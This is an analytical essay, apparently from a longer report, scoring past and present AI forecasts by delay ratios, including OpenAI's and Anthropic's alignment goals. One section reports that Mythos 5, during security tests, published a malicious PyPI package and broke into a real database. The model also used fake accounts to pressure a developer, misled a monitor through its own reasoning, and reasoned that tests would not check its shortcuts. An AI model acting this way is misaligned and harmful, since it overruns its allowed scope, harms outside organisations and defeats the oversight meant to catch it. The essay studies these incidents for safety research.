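In January 2026, Cotra made ten forecasts about what would happen by the end of the year. She gave five of them an 80% chance of coming true and the other five a 20% chance, which implies about five successes. She checked them in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and scored full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad. They could probably also make a simple story game that people would buy. Her hardest mathematical forecast was a paper fit for a top journal. She thought AI systems had met it at least in spirit, although they still explained their proofs badly.

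No AI had organised a wedding for 100 guests, and she could not tell whether one could manage a child's birthday party. She estimated that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She graded her own forecasts, with help from two AI models, but had published the criteria in advance.

Mathematics then advanced much further. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for solving seven famous questions, the Millennium Prize Problems. In 2025, when only one had an accepted solution, the panel's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to, by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Armstrong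 and colleagues had used this problem in 2014 to illustrate how hard it is to predict an insight. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof has 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

The panel's official score will take years to reflect this, because its question depends on the institute's acceptance, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of this rule. His forecast will almost certainly score well, even though AI had solved two of the problems by the end of 2026. Strict rules make a forecast easy to score, but here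 the score won't show whether AI solved the problems, which is what most people care about.

Mayland's own estimate for 2030 was 40%, twice the experts' median. His main reason was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. The first AI solution came from a competitor about 20 months later. If a solution from any company counts, the delay ratio is 1.1.

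### FrontierMath, from 5% to 97.6%

FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a program can check, and mathematicians wrote them to be new so that a model can't recall a published solution. Problems in the first three tiers might take a doctoral student several days, and those in the fourth are harder. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved.

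In the summer of 2025, the expert panel forecast the best score on the three easier tiers, which was then 19%. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. A model that can solve nearly all of Tier 4 can almost certainly solve three-quarters of the easier problems, so the median forecast has a delay ratio of about 0.2 or less.

Yet the AI Digest respondents had been almost exactly right about the same benchmark one year ahead. The time horizon probably explains much of the difference. A one-year forecast could follow the recent trend, but the experts, forecasting to the end of 2030, assumed that progress would slow down. They expected a rise from 19% to 75%, or about ten percentage points a year, while the best score rose by about 17 points during 2025, from o3's 24% to 40.7%. On average, they gave a 28% chance that AI in 2030 would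 be only slightly better than in 2025.

The FrontierMath case is strong because the measure was fixed and public, but AI tends to improve fastest on benchmarks with checkable answers. Scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose just as steeply. FrontierMath problems also require answers, whereas mathematicians mostly want proofs. This difference matters less because models proved major open conjectures in the same year.

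### Driving, laundry and the use of AI at work

Forecasts about physical tasks have more often been too early. Respondents to Grace's 2016 survey expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but Alexander found that none could in 2023. The 2022 respondents gave a date of 2027. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that early forecasts put mass adoption of self-driving vehicles in the 2020s, and it projects a more gradual path. The report is weaker evidence than a tournament because it describes the forecasts generally instead of counting scored ones.

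The panel's forecasts on driving will be a better test. Driverless vehicles provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert expected 27 times that share, 7.3%, in 2027 and 20% in 2030. Mayland expected only 2.2% in 2027, which is what the share would be if it doubled every year. He thought companies would still have to build the cars and satisfy regulators city by city after the technology worked.

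Economic uptake doesn't fit either pattern neatly. The Metaculus forecasters slightly overestimated the economic indicators they were asked about, while the AI Digest respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. Revenue and economic indicators measure different things, since customers can spend a lot on AI before it changes the wider economy. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, a forecast nobody can score yet.

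### Has the usual error reversed?

Older and modern AI forecasts differ in kind, so comparing them is weak evidence that forecasters went from too optimistic to too pessimistic. Much of the older record consists of bold claims by individuals about whole mental abilities, often concerning their own projects, while the modern record consists mainly of median answers from large groups about test scores. A median is less extreme than the boldest answer in a group, and Michie's survey suggests that the median researcher of 1972 was not wildly wrong.

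The choice of questions has changed too. Tournament organisers need outcomes they can check, and so do developers who train models. Cotra similarly notes that she chose her own milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which favoured AI. A tournament that asked how well AI would handle weddings, building repairs and office politics might well have found forecasters too optimistic.

People still make bold claims of the old kind, and some still fail. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. If this means being better than people at every kind of mental work, it had not happened by August 2026, when Cotra judged that AI still lacked the reliability and judgement to organise a wedding.

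A fairer comparison keeps the ability roughly constant.

| Ability | Early forecast and delay ratio | Median forecast in 2016 and delay ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Proving important theorems | Simon, 1957, ten years: 3.9 to 6.9 | 50 years: 0.2, counting the unit distance result of May 2026 |
| Translation | Dostert, 1954, five years: 14 for parity with professionals | Seven years, for parity with a fluent amateur: between 1.0 and 1.3 |
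| Skilled work with the hands | M.I.T., 1973, three years to replace a faulty diode: above 10 | About five years to fold laundry: above 1.2 |

The criteria in each row are similar but not identical, and three pairs can't establish a general rule. Still, the error clearly changed direction in mathematics, while in translation and manual work it seems only to have shrunk. Treating the optimism of the 1950s as a permanent bias would have been a serious mistake in mathematics. Multiplying the wait estimated in 2016 by four, the ratio for Simon's chess forecast, would have put machine proofs of important theorems in about 2216.

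## Present claims about abilities that matter for alignment

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Since 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic have set dates for several parts of this work, and one of those dates has passed. People who doubted that models would soon have risky abilities, such as recognising when they are being tested or working alone for a day, were much less specific, so a delay ratio can rarely be calculated from what they said. But their statements can now be compared with measurements.

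### Four years to align a superintelligence

In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI set itself the goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". A superintelligence here is an AI system much smarter than people. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success, but it was optimistic. It set up a team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

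Under the success criterion in a footnote, OpenAI would have to produce evidence and arguments that convinced "the machine learning and safety community" that it had solved the problem. This is a better criterion than most forecasters give because it leaves the verdict largely to outsiders, although it is hard to tell when a whole community is convinced.

Leike explained the plan three weeks later in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team would work only on how to align one AI system with one set of human values. Other people would have to decide which values and prevent misuse. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good as a person at alignment research, and then use it on the harder problem. His timetable was roughly this:

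1. By mid-2025, know which techniques to use, so that most of the remaining work is engineering.
2. By mid-2026, have mostly finished the automated researcher.
3. By mid-2027, have used it to solve the core problems.

Leike thought the problem was "very tractable". He wouldn't be worried if the project took longer because AI models were not yet capable enough to help, since the problem would then be less urgent too. He said OpenAI would have to tell the public if it missed the goal for other reasons.

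The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never got close to 20% and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. Several more safety researchers had left by August, according to Fortune (2024).

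The deadline is still seven months away, so we know only that the delay ratio is above 0.85. Like the Dartmouth proposal, this plan depended on conditions that did not hold. But OpenAI has less excuse than McCarthy did, because it controlled both the team and the chips.

The deadline for Leike's second milestone has already passed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) gives March 2028 as the company's goal for an automated AI researcher, which it says could also work on alignment. If OpenAI meets that date, the milestone will have taken 4.7 years instead of three, a ratio of about 1.6. OpenAI also says it does not yet know how to get safely to AI systems that build their own successors and stay aligned, so it has not met its own criterion from 2023.

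### Detecting most model problems by 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic, the company he runs, had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years (by some time between 2030 and 2035). The second claim is his forecast, and it would be unfair to score the 2027 target as one.

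Amodei was optimistic because researchers had recently made progress on an old obstacle, which is that a neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated words and ideas. This happens because the network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers got round the problem with sparse autoencoders, small separate networks that learn to describe the model's activity as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Many of these items match a recognisable concept, such as music that expresses discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million of them in one medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion, in which case the researchers had found about 3% or less.

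Researchers had also begun to trace circuits, the paths by which one concept in a model leads to another. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates "Texas" and then "Austin". But they had traced only a few circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected there to be millions.

"Most model problems" is an awkward criterion because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers can get around this by planting flaws. In an experiment Amodei describes, one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. A reasonable lenient criterion would be to find most planted flaws. The strict criterion would be to find, before release, most of the serious problems that later come to light, since flaws that arise on their own may be harder to spot than planted ones.

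By the strict criterion, the evidence from 2026 is poor. Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release audit of Claude Mythos 5 had not warned of the behaviour the model showed when it broke into a real company's database during a security test. Even when investigators re-examined the incident, interpretability tools gave only weak hints that the model's statements might not match its internal state. One tool produces a written description of the model's internal activity, but the description sometimes contains fabrications. Another only scores how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. The investigators trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than either tool, mainly because researchers have more experience with those kinds of evidence.

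The goal has not yet been met or missed. If interpretability takes five years, the low end of Amodei's range, the goal's delay ratio will be about 2.9 with "by 2027" read as before the year starts, or 1.9 with it read as before the year ends. Missing the goal would not mean that alignment had failed. Leike said in 2023 that interpretability was neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment, and that there was a good chance of solving alignment just by studying how models behave.

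### A research intern by September 2026

OpenAI announced its other two goals on a livestream on 28 October 2025. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "we think it is plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. On the day of the livestream, Altman also wrote on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of chips and that OpenAI might totally fail to reach these goals. According to The Decoder, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the intern was meant to speed up human research significantly, while the researcher would run its own projects fully autonomously.

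On 6 September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition does not include speeding up research significantly or the number of chips.

The published measurements show that OpenAI's researchers use AI agents heavily. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on them. In total, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure measures running time, so eight hours an agent spends failing at a task count as a full workday. Success rates had generally risen since January, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

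By its own definition, OpenAI met the goal on time, with a delay ratio of about 1. The definition seems fair, since human interns also work under direction and need help. The result is a large advance on July 2023, when Leike said his team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it "just not very useful". Pachocki's criterion is harder to judge, because researchers were each running more experiments but also had more computing power, and OpenAI expected research as a whole to speed up less than its figures might suggest.

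The main weakness is that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and graded the result. Fortune (2026) pointed to this when it said the company had succeeded by its own metrics. Kurzweil's predictions also did far better in the counts he commissioned than in those by independent volunteers.

The second goal could have the same problem. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as wanting to have "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and to "define what that means". Outsiders would do well to hold him to Pachocki's description, a system that runs its own research projects. In August 2026, high-level planning still made up very little of what OpenAI's agents produced, and people still decided what to study and which results to pursue.

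| Goal | Who judges success | Deadline | Delay ratio in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the core problems of aligning superintelligence (OpenAI, July 2023) | Machine learning and safety researchers | July 2027 | Open, above 0.85 |
| Interpretability detects most model problems (Anthropic, April 2025) | Nobody named | Start or end of 2027 | Open, above 0.9 or 0.6 |
| Automated research intern (OpenAI, October 2025) | OpenAI | September 2026 | About 1 |
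| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI, October 2025) | OpenAI | March 2028 | Open, above 0.45 |

### Four security tests that reached the real internet

Some of the best evidence about risky abilities comes from accidents. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to hack a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration mistake.

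The most serious incident involved Mythos 5. The model read that one of the fictional company's users regularly installed a Python package, and that nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, the public library where most programmers get Python software. It decided to register the name, publish malicious code under it and wait. It spent most of its 1,881 actions trying to get an account, including by looking for a phone number and cryptocurrency to pay for one. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably automatic scanners at security companies. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database.

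Throughout the incident, the model mostly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether it could have recognized that it wasn't, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1%. In one of these cases, it wrote that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it was again fairly confident that everything was simulated.

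The model could therefore recognise real systems, but rarely did so when it mattered. The car wash question had shown the same weakness on a small scale.

Not knowing that the systems were real doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic reran the model from the point before it committed to its plan, adding clues that the systems were real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, the same as before. Only telling the model outright that the host was live on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

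Momentum seems to be a better explanation. The model stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder of which systems were in scope, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Anthropic could not find a single root cause. It also withdrew its July statement that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated, saying it had relied too much on the model's own account.

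Two other models failed in different ways. An unreleased research model tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was using a complete replica. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic re-ran the episode from earlier points, it usually carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the name matched.

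A forecast that models will "recognise their surroundings" by some date could be judged true or false of the same model, depending on how strictly someone scores it. A lenient scorer would accept a model that can tell real surroundings from simulated ones when asked, while a strict one would require it to notice without being asked, draw the right conclusion and change what it does. Safety mostly depends on the strict version, but tests usually measure something closer to the lenient one.

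### Recognising tests, hiding aims and working alone

Dated claims that these abilities would be hard to build are rare. The closest are remarks about what models could not yet do, often made by people who worried that models soon could.

On recognising tests, another footnote in OpenAI's 2023 announcement lists assumptions that could break down in future. One is "our models' inability to successfully detect and undermine supervision during training" (supervision means the checks that developers use to grade a model's work). OpenAI gave no date, but the assumption no longer looks safe. Anthropic used an AI classifier to find training episodes in which a model recognised a constraint and argued for getting round it. For Mythos 5, the classifier flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of episodes, depending on the stage of training. In 42% of the flagged episodes, or about one in 100 of all episodes,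 the model's justification was that the tests wouldn't check. These cases were mild and the model wrote them out in plain view, so it had undermined supervision only in a weak sense.

Testers now have to allow for models that recognise when they are being tested. On 4 August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond what it was allowed to do in a security test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic agree that newer models behave better but disagree about whether this is because they are better trained or because they know they are being tested.

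If the second explanation is right, the improvement could disappear outside tests. But in Anthropic's attempts to recreate its own incident, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they wrote that their surroundings were simulated, so believing they were in a test seems to have made them behave worse.

Amodei wrote in April 2025 that nobody had seen solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world situations. That stopped being true of deception within about 16 months, when Mythos 5 used fake accounts in the UK AISI test to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. It took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

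Deceiving someone to finish an assigned task is different from having a secret goal. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the task and no attempt to hide evidence. Hidden aims remain possible, but these cases aren't evidence of them.

Leike said in 2023 that being a consistent liar, one whose story holds up under questioning, is "not that easy" for a model. He did not say when it might become easy. Mythos 5's answers were inconsistent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1% or 2% when asked why it was going ahead anyway. It also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the question included a promise to keep its answer private, compared with 13% without the promise.

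A model may not need to be good at lying to mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the model's actions, it flagged about half of them.

Whether models can work alone for a day depends on how the day is measured. Each run in the four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a model can keep going that long, but the models spent much of that time on things like trying one email provider after another. METR's measure counts the hours a human expert would need and requires 80% reliability. By that measure, the best result in May 2026 was only about three hours. Leading models now often finish tasks that would take a person a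 day, but they do so well under 80% of the time, and OpenAI's figures show how much help agents were still getting in the summer.

### Why errors in opposite directions do the most harm

A developer usually needs a safeguard before the danger arrives, so the time between the two matters more than either date. If T is the expected wait and r the delay ratio, then

margin = r(danger) × T(danger) − r(safeguard) × T(safeguard)

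Suppose a developer expects a safeguard in two years and the danger in four, which leaves a margin of two years. If both take twice as long as expected, the margin grows to four years, and if both take half as long, it shrinks to one, but the safeguard comes first either way. But if the safeguard takes one and a half times as long and the danger half as long, the safeguard arrives after three years and the danger after two, which leaves a year without protection. Neither error is large by the standards of this field.

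There are good reasons to expect errors of this kind. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety goals are forecasts about their own projects, and forecasts of that type have usually been too optimistic. Forecasts of test scores have recently been too pessimistic, and several risky abilities improve in the same way as test scores. For example, developers can train a model on millions of attempts at a capture-the-flag hacking exercise because a program can check whether each attempt succeeded. They can't train a model to be free of undiscovered problems in this way, because no program can check for that.

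Amodei's dates imply a gap between powerful AI and interpretability. He thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, at least three years before the earliest date in his range for interpretability. He suggested that export controls on chips could give the United States a lead of one or two years over China, and that American companies could use part of it to catch up on interpretability. Even a two-year lead is shorter than the gap, so for interpretability to be ready in time, it would also have to arrive sooner than he was betting, or powerful AI would have to arrive later than his earliest dates.

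Slowing down the risky side is also harder than it sounds. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, computing power for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%. But researchers moved much of their work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so the restriction did little to slow the company's research overall. It may still have been worthwhile, because it applied to the model that worried OpenAI most.

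### The case for optimism

Leike's main hope was that AI would do much of the safety research. If it did, the two waits in the formula would no longer be independent, because more capable models would make both the dangers and the safeguards arrive sooner. This is the best reason to think the gap doesn't have to widen.

AI already does some of this work. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic used an automatic filter to search 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million it flagged. A person working full time would have needed nearly 400 years to review those at five minutes each. Claude's review found nothing worse than the four known incidents. An earlier, less thorough AI search had missed the transcripts that contained the fourth.

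Leike's argument for trusting AI with harder research was that judging such work is easier than doing it. If one model writes a program and another points out a bug, a person can usually confirm the bug much more easily than find it. He also proposed a way to check whether the critic holds anything back:

1. Take a good piece of work and make a copy with a subtle flaw.
2. Train a model to tell the two versions apart, which shows how often it can detect the flaw.
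3. Ask the model to criticise the flawed version, and count how often it mentions the flaw.
4. Compare the two results. If the model can detect 90 flaws in 100 but mentions only 60, there are problems it could report and doesn't.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Leike, worried that people might accidentally train critics to write criticism that merely sounds good. Leike agreed that this was a serious concern and wanted to measure it. Mythos 5's success in persuading a monitor in 2026 supports Filan's concern, because it shows that a judge can go wrong when it relies on the explanation of the model it is judging. It also suggests that showing the judge only the actions could help.

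Safeguards less ambitious than interpretability look fairly strong. Anthropic's anti-hacking filters for Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. (It had switched such filters off for the exercises, as testers normally do.) In a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's newest models. The newer models' rates are still high, although the testers were trying to provoke failures. On a separate test of how far models twist evidence to suit themselves, scored from 1 (best) to 10, the median fell from 4 for Mythos 5 to 1 for both newer models. Anthropic had not been closely tracking this fault when it trained them, so broader alignment training may fix some problems that nobody has yet identified.

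Machine-checked proofs about software are another reason for hope. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. A proof covers every input the theorem describes, while a test covers only a sample. A simple program can check each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Such proofs used to be extremely slow to produce, and the one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. If they become quick to produce, developers could build much more secure software for confining AI systems.

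They would not do the same for the models themselves. To prove that a program is safe, someone first has to state exactly what "safe" means, and nobody can yet formally define what it means for a language model to have no harmful aims. Similarly, nobody in 1961 could give Shannon an exact description of the brain. A proof also holds only if people use the software as the theorem assumes. Mythos 5 reached the internet through a connection that a configuration mistake had left open, not through a flaw in any library.

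## Turning the record into a forecast: a worked example

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing an Israeli high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked the members to write down how much longer a finished draft would take. Their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. As Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the team carried on as if nothing had happened and finished eight years later. The delay ratio was therefore about 4.

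Fox already knew about the other teams when he wrote down his estimate, but it was as optimistic as everyone else's. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later called the first way of estimating the inside view, because it starts from the details of the project, and the second the outside view. Reference-class forecasting applies the outside view using real data. For a new claim about AI, the data can be the delay ratios of earlier claims.

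### Evidence from roads, railways and dams

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, advised planners to ask how long similar projects usually take, as well as what might go wrong with their own. Each possible mishap may be unlikely, but the chance that at least one will happen can be high. They thought this method was limited for questions that seemed essentially unique, such as when somebody will find a cure for leukaemia, because there are hardly any similar cases to learn from. The question of when machines will gain a new mental ability looks much the same.

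Their partial remedy was to compare projects by the percentage they went over budget. Projects in different technologies may have very different costs, but these percentages are still comparable because they depend largely on how realistic the budgets were. The delay ratio does the same for time, which justifies putting a forecast about Go in the same table as one about translation.

Few people look for such comparisons unprompted. In 1993 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect statistics from the past. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that none of the several hundred transport forecasts they reviewed used a reference class.

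Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports average cost overruns of 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. He worked out for the British government how much planners should add to their budgets. A railway budget raised by 40% has an even chance of being enough, and one raised by 57% has an 80% chance. The engineering firm Ove Arup applied these figures to a planned Edinburgh tram line with a base cost of £255 million, and got £357 million for an even chance and £400 million for an 80% chance. The line's promoter had allowed about £320 million.

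*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles on the method and found that most tests favoured it. The method improved cost forecasts for 420 Turkish public buildings, mainly before the design stage. Once designs existed, statistical methods that used the detailed estimates did better. A long study of one Danish megaproject found no improvement, and in a study of 57 hydropower projects the method ruled out some good investments along with the bad ones.

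The numbers from construction don't carry over to AI. In the review, transport projects overran their schedules by an average of 23% and hydroelectric projects by 74%, which are delay ratios of about 1.2 and 1.7. Engineers already know how to build roads, but many of the people who made claims about AI needed an idea that nobody had had yet.

### The choice of class

The main objection to the method is that the choice of reference class can determine the forecast. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek points out that the same event can belong to several classes, and its probability can change with the class used. He argues that every major account of what probability means has this problem, so calling a forecast a personal judgment does not avoid it.

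Kahneman and Tversky illustrated the trade-off with the example of predicting a new book's sales. Sales figures for books in general are plentiful, but those books vary too much. The author's earlier books are a better match, but there may be only two or three. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls the choice "both art and science", which is true but gives a forecaster little guidance.

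*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that the problem gets easier for someone who makes many predictions at once, although statistics alone can't solve it for a single case. A forecaster judging one claim about AI therefore can't rely on statistics alone to choose a reference class, and should try several and publish the result for each.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest also checking whether the pattern would survive if history had gone slightly differently. If IBM had never built Deep Blue, the first program to beat a chess champion in a match might have been Deep Fritz in 2006, and Simon's ratio would have been 4.9 instead of 4. The Go ratios are more sensitive to such changes. If nobody had combined deep neural networks with Monte Carlo search until 2024, Coulom's ten-year forecast would have been exactly right.

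### The pooled delay ratios

This table brings together eleven of the scored claims.

| Claim | Ratio, lenient criterion | Ratio, strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Go without a head start in ten years (Coulom, 2014) | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Go in a hundred years (Hut, 1997) | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Chess champion in 1997 (Levy, about a decade earlier) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A robot that copies block structures (Minsky and Papert, 1968) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
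| Translation in five years (Dostert, 1954) | 1.9 | 14 |
| A really useful artificial brain in 20 years (Good, 1958) | 3.2 | Above 3.4 |
| An important theorem in ten years (Simon, 1957) | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| Chess champion in ten years (Simon, 1957) | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| A program that learns mostly by reading, in five years (Lenat, 1989) | 6 | Above 7 |
| A robot that replaces a faulty diode, in three years (M.I.T., 1973) | Above 10 | Above 10 |
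| Naming everyday objects in two months (Papert, 1966) | 310 | Above 350 |

The plain average of the lenient column is about 31, even with the diode entered at only 10. Ten of the eleven claims have ratios far below this average. Papert's summer project accounts for 28 of the 31, and without it the average drops to 3.2. The average also barely reflects the pessimists' errors. Hut was wrong by a factor of five, but replacing his 0.19 with a perfect 1 would raise the average by less than 0.1.

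The median is much steadier. It is 3.2 in the lenient column (2.6 without Papert) and about 5 in the strict column. Averaging the logarithms of the lenient ratios and converting back gives 2.9.

### Six steps from a claim to a probability

Someone who has to judge a new claim can work through these steps:

1. Write down the claim with its date and a success criterion that a stranger could apply.
2. Choose a reference class, and record the reasons before looking up its ratios.
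3. Find the median ratio and the spread, counting open claims as lower bounds.
4. Correct for selection, since people mostly remember the worst misses.
5. Adjust for differences between the new case and the old ones.
6. Publish a probability and the date on which someone will check it.

The fourth step can make a large difference. Suppose people are twice as likely to remember a claim with a ratio above 3 as one with a lower ratio. Each claim above 3 should then count half as much as the others. Six of the eleven lenient ratios are above 3, so the median falls from 3.2 to about 1.8. Nobody knows how much more likely people are to remember the bad misses, so a careful forecaster would try more than one figure.

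For the fifth step, Flyvbjerg allows planners to add less than the class suggests only if they have evidence, beyond their own confidence, that they estimate costs significantly better than the planners of the earlier projects did.

People often skip the last step. Open Philanthropy found no sign that anyone connected with the best-known long-range forecasting studies had gone back to check the forecasts. It recommends comparing forecasts with a simple baseline, because a forecaster can look good by answering only easy questions. Here the baseline could give every dated claim the same probability.

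### The 2027 interpretability goal

Anthropic's goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027 is a convenient example because its deadline is close. The calculation uses the lenient criterion, finding most planted flaws, and treats the end of 2027 as the deadline.

Let *m* be the median delay ratio of the class and *s* the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of its ratios. A log-normal model assumes that these logarithms follow a bell curve centred on ln *m*. Success by the claimed date means a ratio of 1 or less, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The chance of success is therefore the share of the bell curve that lies below 0:

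chance of success by the claimed date = Φ(−ln *m* / *s*)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a point measured in standard deviations from its centre. If *m* is 4 and *s* is 1, the curve is centred at ln 4, or about 1.39, so 0 is 1.39 standard deviations below the centre and about 8% of the curve is below 0. With *s* = 1, roughly two-thirds of the ratios are within a factor of 2.7 of the median.

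The second column of the next table uses this formula, and the third corrects the result for the time that has already passed. The goal dates from April 2025, and by December 2026 about 1.6 of its 2.7 years had passed without success, so the ratio can no longer be below 0.6. With *m* = 2, the model gives a 24% chance of success by the deadline, but 11 percentage points of that are for the period that has passed. Ruling out that period leaves 13 points out of the remaining 89, or a 15% chance.

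| Median ratio *m* (with *s* = 1) | Chance when Anthropic set the goal | Chance in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 28% |
| 2 | 24% | 15% |
| 4 | 8% | 6% |

If "by 2027" means before 2027 begins, only a few weeks remain, and the chance with *m* = 2 is under 2%.

These values of *m* and *s* are illustrative rather than measured, and *m* depends heavily on the class of claims chosen. Five of the claims in the pooled table are, like this goal, about the forecasters' own projects: the block-copying robot, translation, learning by reading, the diode and the naming of objects. Their median is 6 under the lenient criteria, which would have given the goal a 4% chance at the outset. Using all eleven claims would have given it a 12% chance.

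A third class consists of safety goals that Anthropic set for itself in early 2026. Its *Previous goals* (2026) records what happened to six of them. In February the company aimed to have an automated way of finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) by January 2027. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. The company finished in October, a ratio of 0.7. An internal report on data retention took 0.9 times as long as planned, and two other goals took about as long as planned. An inventory of what extreme security would require took 4.2 times as long. The sixth goal, on alignment, has a ratio above 1.1 because Anthropic retired it after the deadline without testing its safety arguments as thoroughly as it had intended.

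The median of the six is about 1, which would have given the interpretability goal an even chance. The choice of class alone therefore moves the forecast from 4% to 50%, so the objection to the method is serious.

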